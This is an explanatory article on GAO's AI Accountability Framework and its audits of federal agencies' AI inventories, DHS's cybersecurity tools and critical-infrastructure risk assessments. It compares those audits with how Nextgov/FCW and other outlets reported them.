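# Nextgov/FCW's Reporting on GAO Audits of Federal AI

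## GAO, Nextgov/FCW and the 2021 framework for auditing AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examining how they spend public money and carry out the law. In 2021 it published the AI Accountability Framework, a method for examining agencies' use of artificial intelligence. Since late 2023 it has issued a series of audits on whether agencies meet their obligations on AI. Nextgov/FCW, a trade news site on federal technology, has reported on many of them.

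### The auditor and the trade site

Congress created GAO in 1921. A GAO audit begins when Congress requires it by law, a committee or member requests it, or the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, starts it on their own initiative. Requests often make news. Nextgov/FCW has reported on a letter from Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, asking GAO to review how hostile actors use AI as a weapon. It has also reported on a request from Republican leaders of the House science committee for a review of state and federal AI regulation.

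Most audits end in recommendations to particular agencies, and GAO cannot order anyone to follow them. An agency may disagree and do nothing, but its head must still tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied with the agency's action. Further pressure has to come from Congress, which controls budgets and can pass laws, or from publicity. The executive branch can also push back. Nextgov/FCW reported that Russell Vought, who heads the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), criticized GAO in new guidance. OMB is the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out AI law and presidential orders.

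Nextgov/FCW was formed from two rival publications. FCW started in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal IT, and Nextgov followed in 2008. They stopped competing in August 2021, when Nextgov's owner, GovExec (2021), announced that it was buying the group that included FCW. The editors and a GovExec executive announced the full merger in May 2023. Until then, according to *Combining FCW and Nextgov* (Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider, 2023), Nextgov had concentrated on emerging technology, while FCW had covered procurement and policy in depth. GovExec (2024) later merged the site's editorial team with that of Route Fifty, its publication on state and local government.

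Nextgov/FCW's readers are federal technology staff and the contractors who sell to them, and GovExec also sells events and marketing services to that market. A GAO audit is practical news for these readers because it may change what an agency buys or what paperwork it requires from vendors.

### Executive Order 13960 and the inventories

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, setting nine principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies, outside national security and defense. Agencies' AI had to obey the law and respect the nation's values, serve a clear purpose and perform well at it, and give accurate, dependable results. It also had to be safe, able to withstand attacks and failures, and understandable. Agencies had to make clear who was responsible for each system, keep its workings traceable, check it regularly, be open about its use and answer for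 the results. Trump also directed OMB to write common policy guidance for putting the principles into practice.

Section 5 of the order requires each agency to publish an annual inventory of its current and planned AI use cases, except those that are classified or sensitive. A use case is one purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI, so a department that runs the same image-recognition product at border crossings and in its warehouses has two. Congress put an inventory requirement into law in December 2022 through the Advancing American AI Act, so revoking the order would not by itself end the duty.

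According to FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*, an early attempt to audit AI at the Department of Defense ran into trouble because the department had no standard definition of AI and no inventories to assess. Without an inventory, auditors cannot draw a fair sample or estimate how much AI goes unexamined. In June 2020, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, recommended both a standard definition and a central repository of AI projects.

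### How GAO made the framework

The nine principles set goals for agencies but don't include a way for auditors to check whether an agency has met them. GAO had been working on that problem since February 2020 and published the resulting framework in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

On September 9 and 10, 2020, the Comptroller General convened a forum of 23 experts from 20 organizations, including federal program managers, state auditors, software developers and civil liberties advocates. GAO staff also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. They compiled a list of practices from this material and counted a practice as "key" only if at least two sources independent of each other supported it. They also used professional judgment and checked the practices' relevance against GAO's existing standards for government auditing and internal control.

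Two sources is a fairly low bar. Their support shows that informed people think a practice matters, but not that it prevents errors. GAO also describes the key practices as independently validated. According to the appendix on methods, GAO sent the draft to the forum's participants, whose discussion had supplied part of the content, and to subject matter experts on its own staff. These reviewers can catch mistakes and omissions, but a trial on a working system, or review by a panel with no part in the drafting, would have been a harder test.

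GAO published the framework on June 30, 2021. It sets no required level of performance and no specific criteria for cybersecurity or privacy, and GAO notes that some practices will not apply to every system. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist and director of its Innovation Lab, told FedScoop that working through the nuances of each use would have taken decades, so his team kept to elements common to all AI development.

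The team also declined to write a code of ethics. Ariga explained why in *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for defense communications and electronics. He said auditors ask whether an organization has stated its values, then assess its processes against them. Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, an assistant director at GAO, added that management, not data scientists, should be responsible for ethics.

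### From principles to evidence

GAO sorted the key practices, 31 in all, under four principles.

| Principle | What an auditor examines | Key practices | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Goals, roles, staffing, risk plans, legal compliance and openness to outsiders | 9 | Recruit, develop and retain staff with skills from several disciplines |
| Data | The data behind the model and the data it runs on once in use | 8 | Assess the variables used in the models |
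| Performance | Whether each component, and the system as a whole, does its job | 9 | Define procedures for human supervision |
| Monitoring | Whether the system stays reliable and relevant over time | 5 | Set the range of acceptable drift |

A 2019 study in *Science* that GAO describes shows why the framework has a separate practice for variables. Developers built a model to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores and identified too few of them for extra care. The model did not use race, so a reviewer who checked only for a race variable would have missed the problem.

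Each practice comes with questions for agencies and auditors, followed by audit procedures. For example, one practice under the performance principle is to assess the whole system against defined metrics. The auditor asks what testing the agency has done to find errors and limitations, who is responsible for that testing, and how far the people affected by the system can test it and give feedback. The auditor then collects the testing records and data, reviews whether the testing was sufficient, and interviews the technical staff.

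That sequence of collecting, reviewing and interviewing recurs across the practices. Khakoo-Mausel told AFCEA that documentation is the key audit method for AI because auditors cannot re-create what an agency did with an AI system, as they can with a traditional static model. To check a single component, auditors also run test cases through the model and measure its accuracy and whether its results are reproducible.

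### A worked example: a benefits model that drifts

Suppose an agency uses a model to sort 10,000 benefit applications a month. Applications that the model rates as clearly eligible go straight to payment, and the rest wait for a caseworker. The model sorted 92% of cases correctly in testing, and managers decided to step in if accuracy ever fell below 88%. Eighteen months after launch it stands at 86%. (The agency and all the numbers are hypothetical.)

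GAO distinguishes two kinds of drift that could be responsible. Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with the training data. For example, many more applicants may now have irregular income from gig work. Model drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. If lawmakers raised the income limit, applicants whose pay slips once made them ineligible may now qualify, and retraining on old decisions would only reproduce the old rule.

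An auditor working through the five monitoring practices would request roughly the following:

- **Planning.** The monitoring plan, its schedule and the tracking documents. How often to check depends on the use: GAO's own contrast is between phishing detection, where attackers keep changing tactics, and recognizing images of an object, where patterns change slowly. If eligibility rules change every year, an annual check of the benefits model could miss months of wrong decisions.
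- **Drift.** The document that set the 88% floor, the risk assessment behind it, and statistical tests comparing recent applications with the training data.
- **Traceability.** Monitoring results over time, change logs and a record of each version of the model. These would show when accuracy crossed the floor and what anyone did about it.
- **Ongoing assessment.** Inspector general audits and outside evaluations, along with the agency's criteria for retiring the model.
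- **Scaling.** If the agency wants to use the model in another program or region, its analysis of the conditions under which that would be appropriate.

The auditor would also interview developers, quality assurance engineers, program managers and data scientists. If the logs showed that accuracy fell below 88% in month eleven and nobody acted until month eighteen, the auditor would probably be more concerned about the seven-month delay than the drift itself, since GAO expects agencies to correct deficiencies promptly and document what they did.

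Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. At 86% accuracy, the model gets 1,400 applications wrong each month. If 2,000 applications come from gig workers and the model still sorts the other 8,000 with 92% accuracy, it makes 640 errors in the larger group and 760 among the gig workers, whose applications it now gets wrong 38% of the time. An auditor would catch this by applying the performance principle, where the practice on bias includes checking whether a system performs differently for different populations.

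GAO does not set an accuracy figure, so the auditor has to take a benchmark from elsewhere. Experts at the 2020 forum suggested using the agency's own requirements, existing law, or established technical standards. In this example, the benchmark is the agency's own minimum of 88%. If an agency had never set a minimum, the auditor could not find that its system fell below it, but could report the lack of one as a deficiency. The method therefore works best on agencies that have already written down what they expect from their systems, which some of the agencies most in need of an audit will not have done.

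### Ariga's case for independent verification

Shortly before the framework came out, Ariga made the case for auditing AI at a data summit run by FCW. He said he was happy to trust agencies' development of AI, but that GAO "fundamentally is in the business of verification", as Smith reported for the trade site MeriTalk. He also argued that GAO had to learn how to audit AI before Congress asked for an audit, because it would be too late to start working out a method once the request came.

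He went further with FedScoop, saying that independent verification is the only way to establish that an AI system is not biased. That seems too strong, since an agency's own testers can find bias, and much of the framework lists things agencies should check for themselves. A more defensible claim is that Congress and the public have little reason to rely on an agency's assurance when nobody outside the agency can check it.

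Outside auditors need access to AI systems, and Ariga saw vendors as the main obstacle. A system may be opaque because it is hard to understand or because the company that built it keeps its workings secret. He told FedScoop that it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could use intellectual property to shield themselves, and he wanted agencies to secure audit rights over the data and technology they buy. He told Vanian (2021), a reporter at *Fortune*, that GAO did not know how the industry would react, but that firms such as Clearview AI, which built a huge database of faces from pictures on the internet, should expect tougher reviews.

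Ariga told FedScoop he was surprised that some people inside government also resisted the idea of accountable AI. Some held that data scientists should reflect the world as it is, and that others should deal with bias and unequal effects. He attributed this partly to training, because many data scientists learn at university to prioritize accuracy and first hear about eliminating bias when they take a government job.

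### What GAO told Congress in 2023 and 2024

On May 16, 2023, Ariga testified about the framework before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Ariga, 2023), summarized two earlier GAO reports and contained no new audit results. It listed all the key practices and mentioned two reviews then under way, one of AI across federal agencies and one of AI at the Department of Homeland Security.

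Much of the testimony concerned staffing. Ariga told the senators that the government had a severe shortage of digital expertise, including in AI, and that GAO had been identifying critical gaps in scientific and technical skills since 2001. He cited an October 2021 roundtable of federal technology leaders and outside experts, where one participant said their agency had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. Others blamed uncompetitive pay, slow hiring and outdated technology that kept skilled staff from using their skills. Participants also discussed a digital services academy, modeled on the military academies, and thought a master's program might suit agencies' needs better than an undergraduate one.

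One participant's vacancy count is weak evidence of the size of a government-wide staff shortage. But agencies do need expertise to apply the framework, because an agency with nobody who understands the model cannot set a sensible range for drift or judge a vendor's test results. MeriTalk reported that another expert advised Congress to put a chief AI officer in every agency and to have a council of those officers review the inventories for processes that AI could transform. The inventories would then help agencies find new uses for AI as well as account for existing ones.

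On January 30, 2024, Ariga testified before the Committee on House Administration about GAO's own use of AI. The hearing covered innovation across the legislative branch, and the committee also heard from the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office. Ariga's written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Ariga, 2024), listed eight GAO AI projects. Three were late-stage prototypes of tools to organize large volumes of text such as public comments, summarize draft legislation that would require GAO to do work, and help with copyediting. Three more were early prototypes, including one to answer questions about published GAO reports. The last two, a help-desk assistant and extended-reality glasses for auditors, were still ideas that GAO was exploring. GAO had also begun deploying a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, supplemented with its own information and security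 controls.

Ariga said the projects followed the framework's principles and would teach GAO about the benefits and risks of AI before it judged other agencies' use. This is GAO's own account, and the statement gave no results from applying the 31 practices to any of the eight projects. GAO's science and technology team had grown from 49 employees in 2019 to 156 in September 2023, and during 2023 GAO answered more than a dozen requests from Congress for technical help with AI bills, hearings and questions. Ariga had also worked with the New York State Auditor's office as it applied the framework.

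Nextgov/FCW (2024) covered Congress's interest in using AI that winter. Aubrey Wilson, a former House Administration Committee aide, told the site that two recent hearings on generative AI showed an "amazing evolution" in an institution not known for cutting-edge technology. GAO's own experiments with AI have since become more formal. Its August 2026 AI strategy makes risk-based governance the first of five pillars and describes an Innovation Lab that takes tools from prototype to production (GAO, 2026).

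## The first audits of agency AI, December 2023 to February 2024

On December 12, 2023, GAO published an audit of AI at 23 civilian agencies. Auditors checked whether the agencies had produced the inventories, plans and guidance that the law and presidential orders required. Eight weeks later, GAO published a much narrower audit of cybersecurity tools at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for which auditors tested a single tool against the AI Accountability Framework. GAO began both audits on the Comptroller General's own authority.

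### Eighteen requirements

GAO worked on the government-wide audit from April 2022 to December 2023. It left out the Department of Defense, whose AI it had recently reported on. The auditors drew 18 requirements from four documents: the AI in Government Act of 2020, Executive Order 13960, an earlier Trump order on American leadership in AI, and a 2020 OMB memorandum on regulating AI. They chose requirements with a clear deliverable, such as a plan, a list or a named official, and looked for evidence that it existed. According to the report's tables, 12 of the 18 requirements applied to five offices with government-wide duties and six to individual agencies, though the report's text reverses these numbers.

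An agency could pass this kind of test without having an AI system that works well. To check the inventories, auditors compared each entry with the official instructions and looked for gaps, duplicates and entries that didn't belong. The methods GAO describes don't include a search for AI that agencies had failed to list, so the audit was much better at catching bad entries than missing ones.

### What the figure of 1,200 uses conveys

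Twenty agencies reported 1,241 use cases for fiscal year 2022, and three reported none. NASA (390) and the Department of Commerce (285) accounted for more than half. GAO classed half of the uses as science, such as counting seabirds in drone photographs. Another 81 involved national security, defense or law enforcement, including a backpack unit that analyzes camera and radar data to detect activity at the border.

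| Stage the agency reported | Use cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In production | 228 | 18% |
| Planned | 516 | 42% |
| Unknown (no stage given) | 346 | 28% |
| Other (an answer not on the form) | 151 | 12% |

Washington Technology, a sister publication, carries Nextgov/FCW's story on the audit under the headline *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds*. The headline is close to GAO's own summary, but according to the fourth paragraph, only about 200 uses were current and 516 were planned. The story doesn't account for the other 500 or so. Someone who read only the headline would probably think the government was running far more AI than agencies had confirmed.

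The figure of about 200 is a minimum, because some of the 346 uses with no stage listed and the 151 with a nonstandard answer may also have been in production. The number in production on these lists could be anywhere from 228 to 725. GAO was loose with the numbers in places. It referred to "About 1,200 Current Uses for AI" in one heading and wrote in the summary that most uses were in the planning phase, although the planned share was 42%. Fung and Lyngaas, reporting for CNN, gave readers a clearer picture by separating the more than 200 uses under way from the more than 500 planned.

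### Errors in the inventories

Only five of the 20 inventories had complete information for every use: those of the Departments of Education and Justice, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Social Security Administration. These five listed 19 uses in total. The other 1,222 uses were in the 15 flawed inventories, which included all the long ones.

GAO found that 13 agencies had left out required details, such as the stage or a contact person. Four had entries with duplicate names. Nine had included a total of 277 research and development entries, despite instructions to exclude them. Removing these would reduce the government's total to 964. The Department of State withdrew 15 entries after deciding that they were not AI.

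Some of the errors seem to be due partly to the form, which offered four stages, one for planned uses and three for uses in production, with no "other" option. The Department of Veterans Affairs wrote "FDA approved" as the stage for one of its medical uses. When GAO counted this as an error, the department replied that none of the choices was accurate and that OMB had accepted its answer. GAO held that the department should have picked from the list and added an explanation in the comments column. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but following them would have put a less accurate label in the inventory.

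NASA's reply to GAO points to a harder problem, which a better form would not fix. The agency said that it relies on its AI practitioners to report their activities faithfully and that some information might not be available.

### What it took to meet every requirement

Ten of the 23 agencies met all the requirements that applied to them individually, 12 met some, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt. The most common failure was not having a complete plan to update the inventory and to fix or retire AI that violated the principles in Executive Order 13960. Eight agencies had no plan and two had an incomplete one. Four agencies with power to regulate AI also lacked a plan for using that power in line with OMB's memorandum.

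The ten include five of the 15 agencies with flawed inventories (Energy, Labor, State, Veterans Affairs and the Agency for International Development), because for this part of the audit GAO gave an agency credit for having an inventory whether or not it was accurate. Another two, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, had reported no AI to list. Only Justice, the National Science Foundation and Social Security met every requirement and also had a complete inventory.

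### Failures at three central offices

The AI in Government Act gave OMB until September 2021 to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. GAO found that more than two years later OMB had only a draft, released in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The delay held up other agencies, because the act also required each of them to publish a plan for following the guidance. GAO marked that requirement as pending for every agency. Fung and Lyngaas led their CNN story with this failure and described the government as years behind on policy, which fits the missed deadline.

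OPM, which sets rules for the federal workforce, had met one of its four requirements. It had sent Congress a plan for defining AI jobs and had identified the skills those jobs require, but it had not created or updated an occupational series, the job classification agencies use in hiring. OPM argued that a single series would not suit work spread across many occupations. The objection is reasonable, but the act also allowed OPM to improve an existing series.

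The third office was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under the 2019 order, a committee it runs had to decide which agencies counted as "implementing agencies" with extra duties. OSTP said it had designated 14, but it had no record of telling them. One agency told the auditors it was "likely" on the list, and two didn't know whether they were.

### The 35 recommendations

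GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

| What GAO recommended | Number | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the AI use case inventory | 15 | The 15 agencies with flawed inventories |
| Write or finish a plan to bring AI into line with Executive Order 13960, or retire it | 10 | Commerce, Education, Health and Human Services, DHS, Interior, Treasury, the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration, NASA, OPM |
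| Review powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | Agriculture, DHS, Interior, Transportation |
| Carry out government-wide duties | 6 | OMB (2), OPM (3), OSTP (1) |

Ten agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations, three agreed in part and four took no position. OMB and OSTP each disagreed with one. Most of the 35 recommendations were still open in the summer of 2024, according to GAO.

OMB accepted that it had to finish the overdue guidance but objected to a recommendation that it publish a roadmap of its coming AI policies. It said a separate schedule was unnecessary because Biden's new order, issued after GAO sent OMB the draft report, already set out OMB's tasks and deadlines. GAO accepted the point and marked the requirement as met, but it still printed the recommendation. It also left in a sentence saying OMB had met one of three requirements, directly above a table showing it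 had met two.

OSTP objected that GAO's draft left out Biden's order and OMB's related guidance. It also said that the implementing agencies were the members of its AI committee, who knew they were members, and that the 2019 order did not require it to notify anyone. GAO conceded the last point but answered that agencies can't carry out duties they don't know they have. GAO's argument is stronger in practice, since some agencies were unsure. But it was holding OSTP to GAO's own general standards on internal communication, which go further than the order did.

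### How the trade story compares with the audit

Apart from its headline, Washington Technology got the main results right: the number of uses at the leading agencies, the five complete inventories, and the 12 agencies that had met only some requirements. Its errors are mostly in the explanations. It names Biden's order as one of the criteria for the audit, but all 18 requirements date from 2019 and 2020. GAO had added the order only as background and as the answer to OMB's missing roadmap. Washington Technology also says two inventories were not AI, when two agencies' inventories each contained some entries that weren't. It presents OMB and OSTP as examples of the 12 agencies, although neither was among the 23.

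The story attributes both disagreements to the timing of Biden's order. That was OMB's reason, but OSTP also denied that it had a duty to tell agencies their status. The difference matters to a contractor or agency official trying to guess what happens next, because a disagreement based only on the order's timing would soon end, while OSTP's might continue.

### When two DHS offices disagree on what AI is

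State's 15 withdrawn entries show how uncertain agencies were about what to count as AI, and the law offered limited guidance. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Executive Order 13960 uses an earlier defense act's definition, which includes systems that learn from data, systems that handle unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, and several other kinds. GAO describes its own framework as broader than either law. The framework's first "wave" of AI includes programs that follow rules written by experts, such as tax preparation software.

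The audit that GAO published on February 7, 2024 centered on this problem. For the 2022 inventory, parts of DHS submitted 79 uses of AI. The department's technology office removed the sensitive ones and those purely for research, among others, and published 21. Two of the 21 were for cybersecurity, and both belonged to a system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, runs to share warnings of cyber threats with companies and other governments. One tool, Automated Scoring and Feedback, is a predictive model that attaches a confidence score to incoming information. The other, Automated PII Detection, looks for personal data in that information.

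In July 2023, after several interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO that the scoring tool was not developed as AI and that they did not consider it AI. The DHS technology office said it had listed the tool because it met the executive order's broad definition. GAO agreed with CISA, reporting that the tool "did not have the characteristics of AI". Candice Wright, one of the two GAO directors who signed the report, told Federal News Network that the tool had a predictive modeling component but "certainly was not AI".

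GAO may well be right, but its conclusion is more confident than the published evidence allows. The report does not show whether the tool meets the definition that governs the inventory, or explain how the model works in enough detail for a reader to check. Its evidence is what CISA's staff said, and another DHS office read the definition differently.

GAO's criticism of the process is better supported. The technology office relied on each part of DHS to say whether its own tools were AI. CISA staff did not know how to get an entry removed, and the scoring tool was still on the public list in November 2023. DHS had no dependable way of deciding whether the tool belonged there, and the same weakness could affect any other entry.

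### Eleven practices for one tool

With the scoring tool excluded, the audit covered only Automated PII Detection. Wright told Federal News Network that this was GAO's first attempt to apply its framework, which was then more than two and a half years old. GAO selected 11 practices from the framework that covered all four of its principles, suited the early stages of adopting AI and were highly relevant to the tool. One analyst rated each practice, and a second reviewed the reasoning.

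| Principle | Practice | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear goals | Mostly implemented | No measure of timeliness, one of the tool's goals |
| Governance | Roles and responsibilities | Partially implemented | Only general project rules |
| Governance | Stakeholder involvement | Fully implemented | Consulted other agencies, companies and civil liberties groups |
| Governance | Specifications | Fully implemented | Documented the requirements and how they served the goals |
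| Governance | Compliance | Fully implemented | Regular privacy reviews and a privacy impact assessment |
| Data | Sources | Not implemented | No record of the development data |
| Data | Reliability | Not implemented | No known assessment |
| Performance | Component documentation | Mostly implemented | Could not show that it had optimized the settings |
| Performance | System documentation | Minimally implemented | No record of test methods before deployment |
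| Performance | Human supervision | Fully implemented | Written procedures for analysts |
| Monitoring | Planning | Partially implemented | Plan covers the larger system but not this tool |

Human supervision was one of the four areas in which GAO passed CISA, because the agency had considered how much human involvement the tool needed and had written procedures for it. At first, staff checked by hand every submission that might contain personal data. When the volume became too great, CISA changed the rules so that the tool sends a submission to an analyst only if it finds more than one type of personal data, such as a name and an email address together. The analyst removes anything unrelated to the threat before CISA shares the rest. The rating doesn't measure how well this process protects privacy, and GAO doesn't report how much personal data reaches other users by mistake.

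CISA failed completely on data sources because it could not document what data its developers had used to build the tool. Officials thought the data might have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The people involved were no longer available, and CISA keeps records for only three years. The tool dates from 2015, before GAO's framework and most federal guidance on AI, so faulting its developers for not following them is a little harsh. But CISA was still updating the tool in May 2022, and without those records neither CISA nor an outside auditor can check whether the data used to build it resembled the personal data it now has to find.

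### The eight recommendations and DHS's reply

GAO recommended that the DHS chief technology officer start verifying inventory entries. Its other seven recommendations went to CISA's director, one for each practice that fell short. GAO wanted CISA to set measures for every goal, define roles clearly, record the data's sources and reliability, document how it tunes and tests the tool, and set a monitoring schedule.

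DHS agreed with all eight recommendations. It said that it had already updated its process for reviewing inventory entries in the fall of 2023 and would tighten that process further. The department did the required work between September 2024 and January 2025, and GAO has closed them all as implemented. Each part of DHS now has an inventory manager who must consult technical staff about whether an AI use belongs in the inventory, and a department-wide lead then reviews the submissions.

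The closure of the recommendation on data sources is less convincing. GAO had asked CISA to document the data used to develop the tool. As GAO describes it, the document CISA produced in January 2025 traces the data the tool now runs on, which is threat information sent in by outside partners. The original development data seems to be lost, so this may be the best CISA could do, but the data GAO asked about is still undocumented.

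### Where Nextgov/FCW's account of the DHS audit falls short

Nextgov/FCW's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* appeared alongside the audit. The headline quotes GAO correctly, and the first sentence explains that the inventory had two cybersecurity entries, one of them wrong. The story names the four practices that DHS had fully implemented and notes that the department agreed with all eight recommendations.

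Nextgov/FCW wrongly describes the test as covering "11 total key practices recommended by GAO in its accountability framework". The framework has 31, and GAO said in its summary that it had selected 11. This detail was evidently easy to miss, since the host at Federal News Network put the number at "something like 16". The score of four out of 11 is correct, but Nextgov/FCW's wording implies that it covers the whole framework.

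The auditors did not test 20 of the practices on GAO's full list, including both practices on bias, the one on risk management, and the one on measuring how well the whole system performs. They also skipped the practice on data security and privacy, which is surprising for a tool meant to protect personal data, although they did look at privacy law under compliance. A reader of the story would not know that DHS's performance on the untested practices was unknown.

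The story also leaves out the disagreement within DHS. It reports as settled fact that the department had mislabeled the scoring tool, but the office in charge of the inventory thought the tool met the legal definition. Readers at other agencies would have learned that DHS had made a mistake, but not that they could face the same dispute over their own predictive models.

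## Audits while the rules changed, December 2024 to September 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies many tasks on AI. In December 2024, GAO published an audit of how agencies had carried out one of them, which was to assess the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order about a month later, on the day he returned to office. GAO published a count of agencies' AI uses in July 2025 and a catalogue of their remaining duties in September.

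### What replaced Executive Order 14110

OMB had put Biden's order into practice through two memoranda in 2024, one on managing AI and its risks and the other on buying it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, calling for an AI action plan and directing OMB to revise both memoranda. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

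M-25-21, whose title begins "Accelerating Federal Use of AI", still requires agencies to control risks. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, health, safety or access to things like housing and credit, or that affect critical infrastructure. A model that sorts benefit applications would almost certainly qualify. Before deploying such a system, an agency must assess its impact and adopt a minimum set of safeguards. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards in writing but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

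The annual inventory duty also survived, since it is in law and Trump left his own Executive Order 13960 in force.

### Seventeen assessments, none with a level of risk

Critical infrastructure includes the systems that supply water, generate electricity and produce food. Nine federal agencies lead efforts to protect its 16 sectors. Biden's order required them to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and report to DHS within 90 days, by January 29, 2024, and every year after that. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector.

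GAO drew six activities from federal guidance on risk and checked each assessment against them.

| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | – |
| Identify potential risks: threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
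| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The main gap was likelihood, which only one assessment covered. To see why a level of risk needs both likelihood and size of harm, suppose a water utility uses AI in two places. Its demand-forecasting model fails about once a year, at a cost of $50,000 each time. There is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year that an attacker tampers with the AI controlling water treatment, which would cost $200 million. (All the figures are hypothetical.)

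The attack would do 4,000 times as much harm as the forecasting failure, but the forecasting failure is 1,000 times as likely. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives an average yearly loss of $50,000 from bad forecasts and $200,000 from attacks, so a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would be worth buying only against the attack. If the chance of an attack were really one in 10,000, the average loss from attacks would drop to $20,000 and the safeguard would cost more than it saved. GAO doesn't prescribe this formula, but setting priorities sensibly requires at least a rough ranking of both harm and likelihood.

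DHS bears much of the blame. It issued its template for the assessments in late 2023, after the 90 days had started, and most agencies followed it. The template didn't ask for likelihood, a level of risk, or a link between each risk and the measures against it, which is why no agency completed those three activities. Officials at CISA, which coordinates infrastructure protection, also told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors, so any probabilities would have been rough.

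GAO did not say which results belonged to which sectors because the information could be sensitive, so the public can't tell which sector's assessment was weakest.

### The recommendation after the revocation

CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps in its guidance and share the result with all nine agencies. This was meant to improve the second round of assessments, due at the end of January 2025. DHS agreed but gave March 31, 2025 as its completion date, two months too late for that round. Trump then revoked the order days before those assessments were due.

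GAO still lists the recommendation as open. DHS attributes the delay to a different order, Executive Order 14239 of March 2025, which led the government to pause implementation of a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while it reviews its policy. In February 2026, DHS estimated that it would finish by March 31, 2027, two years after its original date.

The revocation ended the order's requirement for yearly AI assessments. But a 2021 law separately requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, so guidance on weighing AI risks would still be useful.

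The watchdog in the headline of Nextgov/FCW's February 2025 article *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* is the DHS inspector general, not GAO, so the article does not cover this audit. The inspector general had identified 20 areas where the department needed to improve its own governance of AI.

### Dodaro's warning about data

On April 29, 2025, Comptroller General Gene Dodaro asked a Senate appropriations subcommittee for $933.9 million for GAO, about 15% more than its budget at the time. Dodaro's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) listed AI among the subjects of GAO's ongoing and future work. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether GAO had done or planned a comprehensive review of how agencies were adopting AI. The official transcript is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*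 (2026).

Dodaro replied that GAO had issued more than 50 reports on AI since 2018 and had developed a framework for auditing it. He also said GAO had done "the first inventory across the Federal Government" of AI uses. This overstated GAO's role, since the agencies compiled the inventories and GAO only checked them.

His main warning was that, in GAO's experience across government, "the quality of the data is not good", though he gave no figures. He said that poor data could make AI systems biased or inaccurate, and that GAO would focus on the problem. Earlier that month, GAO's *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2025) had similarly told Congress that AI tools for detecting fraud need error-free data, which some agencies would struggle to supply.

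MeriTalk reported the warning accurately but named Senator Martin Heinrich as the questioner. It also reported that GAO had tripled its staff working on AI, when Dodaro was talking about science and technology staff in general.

Markwayne Mullin, the subcommittee's chairman, told Dodaro that the subcommittee would not be able to increase GAO's budget and that every agency had to become more efficient. Dodaro answered that senators could help by getting agencies to give GAO reliable information faster.

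### What GAO counted in July 2025

Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey asked GAO to review agencies' work on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using or planning to use it. It compared the 2023 and 2024 AI inventories of 11 of them, leaving out the Department of Defense, which is exempt from the inventory requirement. To identify the generative AI entries, GAO staff read the names and summaries in OMB's combined files and asked each agency to check the result. Veterans Affairs didn't respond in time, so its generative AI figures are based only on GAO's reading of the entries.

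| Agency | All AI entries, 2023 | All AI entries, 2024 | Generative AI, 2023 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 157 | 271 | 7 | 116 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 1 | 27 |
| Homeland Security | 41 | 183 | 5 | 36 |
| Interior | 38 | 180 | 0 | 26 |
| Energy | 178 | 79 | 16 | 26 |
| Commerce | 49 | 57 | 1 | 17 |
| State | 31 | 51 | 1 | 18 |
| General Services Administration | 0 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
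| NASA | 33 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| National Science Foundation | 0 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **571** | **1,110** | **32** | **282** |

The growth was uneven. Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and Interior together added 473 entries, while the net increase for all 11 agencies was 539. GAO picked agencies known to be pursuing generative AI, so the ninefold rise may be steeper than the rise across the whole government.

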